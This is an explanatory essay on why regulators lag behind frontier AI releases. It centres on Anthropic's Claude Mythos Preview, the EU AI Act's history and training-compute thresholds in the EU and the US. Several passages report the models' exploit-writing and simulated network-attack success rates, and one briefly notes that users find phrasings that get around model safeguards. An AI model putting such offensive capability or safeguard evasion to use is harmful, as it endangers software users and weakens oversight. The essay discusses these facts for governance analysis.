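# Why regulators struggle to anticipate AI model releases, and whether rules on how developers work can keep pace

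## How a regulator learns that a new model is coming

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, code and images and can do many different jobs, from drafting a letter to writing software. A few companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, and release new versions every few months. Governments in the European Union, the United States and China have begun to regulate these companies, but statutes take longer to write than models take to train, and officials often learn what a model can do at the same time as the public. Legal scholars call this gap the pacing problem. One proposed answer is the process rule, which requires developers to carry out and document certain steps, such as assessing how people could misuse a model before releasing it, regardless of what the model can do.

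The gap was clear on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model was so good at hacking. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

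Hacking takes two skills, finding a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) and writing an exploit (the code that uses it). Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but mostly failed to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On that account, there was no hacking project for a regulator to ask about.

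Outsiders could check little of this at first because software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret. The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, and AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show whether the attack would work on a well-run bank. The research group Epoch AI later pooled about fifteen benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more doubtful about the model's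 ability to find flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and some of the surge in flaws found elsewhere may come from the $100 million of free usage that Anthropic was offering.

Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got Mythos at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Access within government was uneven. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the limited release, the Miami Herald reported, but a briefing gave them much less than access to the model would have. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the National Security Agency was using Mythos and a Commerce Department testing centre was reportedly evaluating it, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to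 protect American banks and power plants from hackers, had no access. Anthropic briefed technology chiefs at other federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

Officials elsewhere knew less, because what a government knew in April depended largely on whom Anthropic had decided to tell. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington in mid-April expecting to discuss the Middle East and private credit, but ended up discussing Mythos. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quotes the new head of the European Banking Authority describing his agency's response as "a process that is starting". Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported that supervisors at the European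 Central Bank were still gathering information so that they could question banks. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026).

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The phrase "pacing problem" goes back at least to 2011, when it was the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book of essays from Arizona State University. The book's introduction uses privacy law as an example. Drafters write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes so that their wording no longer fits. The clearest statement of the problem is in Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011), which argued that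 technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. Some problems would then fall under obsolete rules and others under no rules. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, thought Mythos was a problem with no rules: "I don't think there is a governance framework that is there".

Starting earlier is not a simple fix, because regulators would then know less about the harms they need to prevent. David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to say how. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could easily have altered how people built and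 used cars, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the same problem of timing when asked about Mythos: "What is the optimum moment to frame the rules of the road?"

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objected that this advice requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Keeping options open costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring air quality. Croy's better point is that ignorance comes in degrees. People could predict far more about the consequences of a new electric car in 1990 than about those of the first cars. Most new AI models are closer to the electric car, because they are versions of something regulators have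 already seen. Regulators struggle to know which version will be much more dangerous than the last.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a recent variant of Collingridge's dilemma, which it calls an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too soon may entrench policies that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The danger of acting early is that a bad rule becomes hard to change, whereas Collingridge's concern was that the technology does so over time. The report proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, an approach it finds in California's frontier AI law: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check what the companies claim.

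### Why a release is hard to foresee

The most common reason regulators don't see a model coming is that developers keep release dates and unreleased models secret for commercial reasons. The public learned of Mythos twelve days early only because someone at Anthropic had misconfigured a publishing system. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that a draft announcement was in an unsecured data store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. By then Anthropic had finished training the model, and early-access customers were testing it. A regulator who relied on public information would have learned of the model too late for advice to shape its training.

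A regulator with full access to a company's plans would still face a harder problem, because developers themselves do not know exactly what a new model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-discussed proposal for governing these models, calls this the unexpected capabilities problem. Developers can forecast a model's loss, its average error on the training task, which is usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. Loss falls smoothly as they add computing power and data, following formulas known as scaling laws. Particular skills do not improve as predictably. Researchers have seen models gain the ability to do modular arithmetic or answer questions in Farsi rather suddenly as they grew, though how sudden these jumps really are is disputed.

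Steady progress can look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose, unrealistically, that every step in AISI's 32-step attack is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times is roughly 0.03. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per step therefore takes the model from nearly useless to dangerous on the measure a security regulator cares about, which is how often attacks succeed.

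Abilities also change after the main training run. Developers and customers fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) and connect them to tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Users find better ways to prompt them. Different versions of a model can also share a name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its tests of a later checkpoint (a state saved during training) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one, and completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to complete. Some of the public argument about whether Mythos was overrated arose because people were discussing different versions of it.

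Test results also depend on how long the testers let a model run. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and a test normally caps how many a model may use. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than tests usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at around $10, so a criminal could easily afford a level of performance that a standard safety test never reaches. Even an honest test report could therefore mislead a regulator about what the model can do.

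Even the meaning of "release" is unclear. Anthropic's staff and early customers used Mythos Preview for weeks before it was announced. Anthropic then gave selected partners access, and Defense One (2026) reported that it later widened the group to more companies and other countries. The model did not go on general sale at any of these stages. A duty that begins "before release" could have begun on any of several dates, or never, depending on a definition that legislators had probably written with ordinary product launches in mind.

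New models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Mythos 5 on 9 June, with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in between. By 6 October it was offering Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals. CISA eventually got access. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported in early July, four weeks after the release of Mythos 5, that the agency was scanning government software with Mythos.

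Anderljung and colleagues described two further problems in 2023, and both descriptions still hold. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Users find phrasings that get around the safeguards, and the same question, such as where a bank's software is weak, may come from the bank's security team or from a thief. The proliferation problem is that abilities spread by open release, theft or imitation. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within about a week users had posted them on public websites. As a rule of thumb, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that competitors would take one to two years to imitate a model's abilities.

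That estimate now looks slow. By May 2026 AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first Mythos checkpoint. The version of Mythos that partners received was clearly stronger, according to Epoch's figures. Still, officials who had spent April learning about one company's hacking model had to deal with another company's within weeks.

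### How much of the lag is a choice

A government can still avoid being surprised. Britain had an institute that had been tracking AI hacking ability since 2023, and it published its own test results on Mythos the month the model was announced. The United States had been cutting CISA, the agency that would normally lead on such a threat. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and President Trump proposed cutting up to another $707 million from its budget. The administration was also in litigation with Anthropic after declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes officials reluctant to engage with the subject at all. Axios could not establish that the turmoil kept CISA from getting access sooner. But a short-staffed agency whose government is in a legal fight with the developer will probably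 get access late, regardless of the technology.

By February 2026, a regulator who was paying attention also had reason to expect a strong hacking model soon. Anderljung and colleagues had listed "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" among their examples of danger three years before Mythos, though they thought no model deployed then posed risks that severe. That month, OpenAI classed its GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" in cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to get that rating.

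AISI's forecasts show that even good staff struggle to predict how quickly models will improve. The institute measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9, so the institute's projection for a year ahead roughly doubled within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Good testers can tell a government what a model does soon after they get access to it, but they could not have predicted in January how large April's jump would be.

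The other part of the sceptic's case is that general law applies to a new model from the first day, without a new statute and whether or not a regulator knows about the model. Someone who uses Mythos to break into a bank commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. A company that lies to customers about its model can face a fraud claim, and a developer that releases one carelessly may have to pay damages for negligence. But these laws mostly operate after the damage. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the loss, which is hard when the attacker is a stranger in another country. These laws also don't give regulators notice of a new model, so the European Banking Authority would not have learned about Mythos in March through a negligence suit.

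### One model under four kinds of rule

Suppose a legislature has written a specific rule, and a developer has just trained a model that can find and exploit software flaws. What happens next depends heavily on how the rule is written.

A capability rule names a dangerous ability, for example by requiring a licence for any model that can write a working browser exploit without human help. Such a rule targets the harm directly and leaves harmless models alone, but someone has to define the test. Opus 4.6 produced an exploit twice in several hundred tries, and it is unclear whether that counts, how many tokens testers should allow, or which checkpoint they should examine. The legislature must also anticipate the ability, because a rule about hacking does not apply to a model with unexpected abilities in biology.

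Under a compute threshold, duties begin when the number of arithmetic operations used in training passes a fixed figure. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a first filter, and said that the scope should later take account of more than compute. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so it can tell a regulator about the model before the model exists. But the figure is a poor guide to danger. A model well above it might be useless at hacking, while the startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. The figure also reflects little of what tools or a bigger budget add after training.

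Under a process rule, the developer has to look for possible misuse, record what it finds and choose safeguards before release. The rule can cover a hacking model even if legislators never imagined one. Anthropic did something like this in April when it tested its model, judged the risk and restricted access. The weakness is that the regulator sees only what the developer thought to look for. A developer that tests with a small token budget can complete every required step and sincerely but wrongly report that its model is bad at writing exploits.

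An entity-based rule applies to a company, usually because of its size or research spending, and covers whatever the company builds. It can cover models deployed internally, so the definition of a release matters much less. Such a rule could have applied to Anthropic in March, while staff and early customers had access to Mythos. It would miss a small firm that fine-tuned an open model for hacking. Targeting large developers or setting a compute threshold only determines whom the law covers, so the law must also specify what they have to do. A legislature that prefers process rules must therefore still decide who has to follow them, and it can use company size, training compute or both.

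## The EU AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, originally used a different trigger for its rules, a system's intended purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the Act took effect, it had a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

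### A law organised by purpose

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into tiers of risk. It banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. The next tier, high-risk systems, included safety parts of products like medical devices and machinery, as well as systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education and border control. A high-risk system's provider (roughly, the company that develops it) had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before placing the system on the market, the EU's legal term for first making it available in the Union. According to Pingen's (2021) summary of the proposal, chatbots counted as limited risk and carried only minimal transparency duties, such as telling people that they were talking to a machine. All other systems, from spam filters to video games, carried no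 duties. The Commission later estimated that this last group made up 85% of all systems.

This was a reasonable way to regulate the AI of the time. The same statistical technique can recommend songs or rank job applicants, but only ranking applicants can keep someone out of a career. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* called the framework "future-proof" and its requirements "principle-based", because the law would state goals such as accuracy and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The Commission could also add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas.

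The proposal's concept of intended purpose was difficult to apply to large language models. It defined the term as the use the provider had in mind and described in its instructions and marketing. The provider of a CV-screening tool knows that employers will use it to rank applicants, so it can test whether the tool marks down women or older people. The provider of a large language model has no fixed list of uses to test, since one customer may summarise contracts with it, another may rank applicants, and a third may write malware. Nobody can measure a model's accuracy for its purpose when each customer chooses a different one. If the provider never mentioned hiring, the model stayed outside the high-risk tier, and the duties fell on whichever firm built a hiring tool on top of it, which would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen.

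Models like this already existed. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a direct ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, since 2020.

### How the institutions rewrote it

An EU law needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate. The Council's chair rotates every six months, and Slovenia held it in late 2021. Its draft applied the Commission's logic to general-purpose systems. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the draft stated that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Without an intended purpose, they would carry no duties unless someone combined them with a high-risk application.

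After taking over the chair, France reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes a draft that deleted the exemption and applied some duties to any general-purpose system "which may be used as high risk". These duties depended on how a customer might use the system rather than on what the provider intended.

The Czech presidency finished the Council's text that autumn. Under its Article 4b, certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and written a further legal act explaining how. According to the cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), this procedure would let governments "keep the final say". National ambassadors approved the text unanimously on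 18 November, and the note is dated 25 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Ministers adopted the Council's position six days later, on 6 December. The position mostly deferred the question of how to regulate general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT had no influence on it.

Parliament was still settling its position in the spring of 2023, so it could observe how people used ChatGPT. On 14 June it voted for a different approach, Article 28b, which applied to foundation models, Parliament's name for large models that other companies build on. The article would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models in an EU database. It covered the underlying model before anyone had built a product from it, whereas the Council's text covered systems, meaning finished products with an interface. Parliament also wrote its requirements into the law itself,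 so they would not depend on the Commission to fill in the details later.

Negotiators from the three institutions were slow to merge these texts. Before their fourth round of political talks, in October 2023, a note from the Council of the EU contained only "potential landing zones" on foundation models, "without concrete drafting proposals". In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, which was also the reasoning behind the Commission's original design. They also had companies to protect, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem*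 (2023) describes industry lobbying to keep foundation models out of the Act.

On 28 November, Spain, then chairing the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) kept Parliament's focus on models but proposed "only very limited obligations", which companies could meet by following a code of practice. Stricter duties applied to models with "systemic risk". A model was presumed to be capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and to have enough reach if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU. The draft also defined such a model as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development". This made the problem of unexpected capabilities part of the legal definition, whereas two and a half years earlier the Commission had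 assumed that a provider could say what its product was for.

The institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises these providers. The Act also kept the high-risk list, so it now regulates some systems by their purpose and some models by their capability.

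### How long it took

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – | – |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1 year 7 months | – |
| Institutions agree on a text | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months | 1 year |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 1 year 8 months |
| First duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
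| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 3 years 8 months |

Legislators needed about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on how to regulate models like it. It took another two years and eight months for the rules to become enforceable, because legislators had to finalise the text and chose to include grace periods. Companies needed time to prepare, and the AI Office had to hire people. But developers release several generations of frontier models in a year, and nobody could enforce the duties for the first year they applied. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview eight months after the duties began and almost four months before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

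Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's chapter on such models, so the chapter will apply last to the models that prompted it.

### The 2026 simplification

The high-risk rules, the oldest part of the design, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until technical standards were ready, by at most 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and set them at those limits, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The change entered into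 force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of rules would have applied.

High-risk systems released during the sixteen-month delay may never have to comply with the rules. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also thinned several duties:

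- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level. They have to "take measures to support" that understanding.
- AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.
- Providers who decide that their system is not high-risk, although it falls in a listed area, have less to enter in the EU's public database.
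- Machinery leaves the Act's direct reach, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The official texts give both practical and economic reasons. Standards bodies were late with the documents that tell providers how to meet the requirements, and member states were late in setting up the authorities to check that they do, which made compliance "heavier than expected". EU leaders had also called in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution" to help European companies compete. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a Cypriot minister presented the new law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The missing standards are a good reason for the postponement, but they don't explain why companies should train their staff less, a change that makes sense only as an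 effort to cut costs.

The chapter on general-purpose AI models remained almost unchanged. The Commission lost the power to give a code of practice formal legal force, and the AI Office became the sole supervisor of most products that developers build on their own models, which would include ChatGPT.

### Was the law too specific, or did the process work?

One reading of this history is that the law failed because it was too specific about purposes. Verfassungsblog's article faults the 2021 proposal for addressing only systems designed for specific purposes and for failing to anticipate large language models. This reading explains why Slovenia, interpreting the text faithfully, concluded that the text placed no duties on the most flexible systems, and why a longer list of uses could not fix the problem. It also fits a ban that legislators added in 2026 on AI that makes sexual images of real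 people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that lack adequate safeguards when such images are a foreseeable result, which suggests that legislators no longer trusted intended purpose alone as a test.

But the 2021 text did apply to ChatGPT, by requiring chatbots to identify themselves, and to any company that built a hiring tool with it, but it placed no duty on the developer of the model. Governments had been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT, and they put off the decision because they disagreed, not because they were taken by surprise. The 2026 delay is even harder to blame on specificity. The high-risk rules were delayed because their requirements were general, as the Commission had intended, and nobody had finished the standards that would make them specific, for example by setting how accurate a system must be.

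The opposite reading, that the legislative process worked, better describes what happened between 2021 and 2024. No company ever had to obey the 2021 text. Legislators saw a new kind of product, changed the bill within about a year and overcame resistance from the EU's three largest economies. The chapter they added last began to apply 28 months before the high-risk rules for listed uses are due to apply.

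The EU was lucky that ChatGPT arrived while the bill could still be changed. Had OpenAI released it in late 2024, the finished law would have had no chapter for it, and the Commission would have had to propose an amendment. The 2026 simplification passed in about eight months, but it mostly eased requirements and had to meet a deadline. Imposing new duties over French, German and Italian objections would probably have taken much longer.

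How quickly law follows technology also depends partly on how rules are made. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022, the same date as the Council's note. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats them as instantly obsolete because ChatGPT appeared five days later. Yet China had new rules on generative AI in force by 15 August 2023, less than nine months after issuing the first set. Its internet regulator can act faster because it does not have to take rules through an elected parliament and 27 governments, but Europeans would not want to copy that arrangement.

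In *A Moving Target*, Leicht doubts that the repair achieved even its own aim. Lawmakers first designed the Act for finished systems, but developers moved to general-purpose models. Lawmakers then added thresholds based on training, but developers began getting better results by letting models compute for longer when they answer. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. This criticism is fair when applied to the thresholds, but weaker against the duty to assess and reduce risks, which applies in the same way however a developer made its model capable.

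The final Act relies less on luck than the proposal did. The Commission can revise both the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold on its own, and a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Verfassungsblog's article had recommended broad powers of this kind, while conceding that they involve some loss of democratic legitimacy. These powers would not have allowed the Commission to extend the law to cover models as well as systems, as the negotiators did in 2023.

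## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 arithmetic operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A training run performs these operations on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and appeared first in President Biden's 2023 executive order and then in SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025. Policymakers in both places wanted to single out the most capable models but had no agreed way to measure capability, so they used training compute instead.

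### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts. The usual formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each training token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, according to the engineering note *FSDP Dominates Parallelism Until Scale Forces Pipeline Trade-offs*. Leading models used roughly 15 trillion tokens of training text, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on that much text would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. The company has to choose the number of parameters and tokens,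 and reserve the chips, long before anyone can test the model.

Compute was also a fair guide to capability, because the scaling laws linked more compute to lower loss, and models with lower loss did better at most practical tasks. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a regulator could track those resources to work out who was training a big model.

The third attraction was that a high threshold spares small firms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, estimated that a 10^26 run cost more than $100 million in 2024, far more than a university or an ordinary start-up could afford. The paper also considers compute harder to manipulate than other technical measures, such as the number of parameters. But it warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a rule based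 on two proxies can easily become poorly matched to its purpose.

### What each law counts

Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined potentially dangerous models in two ways. The first definition, written two and a half years before Mythos, described dangerous abilities, including "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The second used only training compute, and it determined which models companies had to report to the government until the Commerce Department replaced it. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A hacking model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could have met the first definition without its developer having to report it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

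The EU counts the cumulative computation used for training. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, this includes pretraining (the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning before deployment. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the systemic-risk category.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law provides no other way for a model to qualify as a "frontier model", so a general-purpose model below 10^26 operations is not one, however capable it is.

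| Rule | Line | What counts | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Computation used to train the model | The company had to report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | 10^25 | All training before deployment, including synthetic data | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission |
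| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | The original run plus later material modifications | The model is a "frontier model" and its developer a "frontier developer" |

### The EU's advance notice

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the training-compute threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The second condition is unusual because it can give a regulator notice of a model before it exists.

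Suppose a company trains the 400-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run takes about 104 days and passes 10^25 operations on day 29. A company that planned the run properly knows the total before day 1 and should notify the Commission by about day 14. If it pretended not to know until the run crossed the threshold, it would still have to give notice by day 43, two months before the run ended and longer before any release, whereas the public had twelve days' warning of Mythos.

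The notification must show that the model meets the threshold. The provider can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. Nobody can yet say how good the model will be at hacking, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but little about what to prepare for. Officials still have time to ask for test plans or find people who can run independent tests. Biden's order also covered companies that intended to build such a model, so the federal government had similar warning until January 2025. SB 53 did not replace it, because developers don't have to tell the state of California that a training run is about to exceed the compute threshold.

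### How the proxy weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15.4 months. A model that just crossed the American threshold in December 2026, using 10^26 operations, could be matched by April 2028 with roughly 9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

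By December 2026, 38 months after Biden's order, training efficiency would have improved about 290-fold if the sixfold annual rate had held throughout. A capability that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would then take about 3.4 × 10^23. The rate is an average over general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a specific skill, such as virology, may not fall as quickly. Still, unless the sixfold estimate is badly wrong, a threshold set in 2023 no longer corresponds to the same level of capability.

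A fixed threshold can miss dangerous small models, and as chips get cheaper it can also cover unremarkable large ones, because firms far behind the leaders can eventually afford to cross it. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited a forecast by Epoch AI of about ten models trained with at least 10^26 operations by 2026, and rapid growth after that.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute a weaker proxy for capability. Both the EU and California count its operations, so a developer cannot use it to avoid the threshold, but it can add a lot of capability without any improvement in pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Progress by this route did not need ever-larger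 models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5, which would have reached 10^27 operations had the pattern held. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

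Neither law counts the computation used to run a model after training, and counting it would hardly help. Running the 400-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 50-million-token attempt at a hacking task uses roughly 4 × 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what its training took. Caputo thinks the Act's wording on training compute would have to be "stretched quite far" to cover the reasoning a model does while in use.

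In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Training a student with 40 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the compute in the earlier example. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated all of those tokens, generating them would take another 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which the EU would count as compute for synthetic data. The total is still less than a sixth of the EU threshold. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it can be much stronger than its own compute suggests, because the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

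### Claude models below the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified in a post, cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the count includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic had led people to expect larger training runs. The programmer Willison (2025) reported that the company told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger.

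Many of the models commonly called frontier models may therefore not be "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53, because one large training run is enough. The definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* cover any developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that intends to use that much on a run it has started. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and a commenter on backslashN's post thought the statement was consistent with Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 having used more. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its large revenues make it subject to the law's fuller set of duties.

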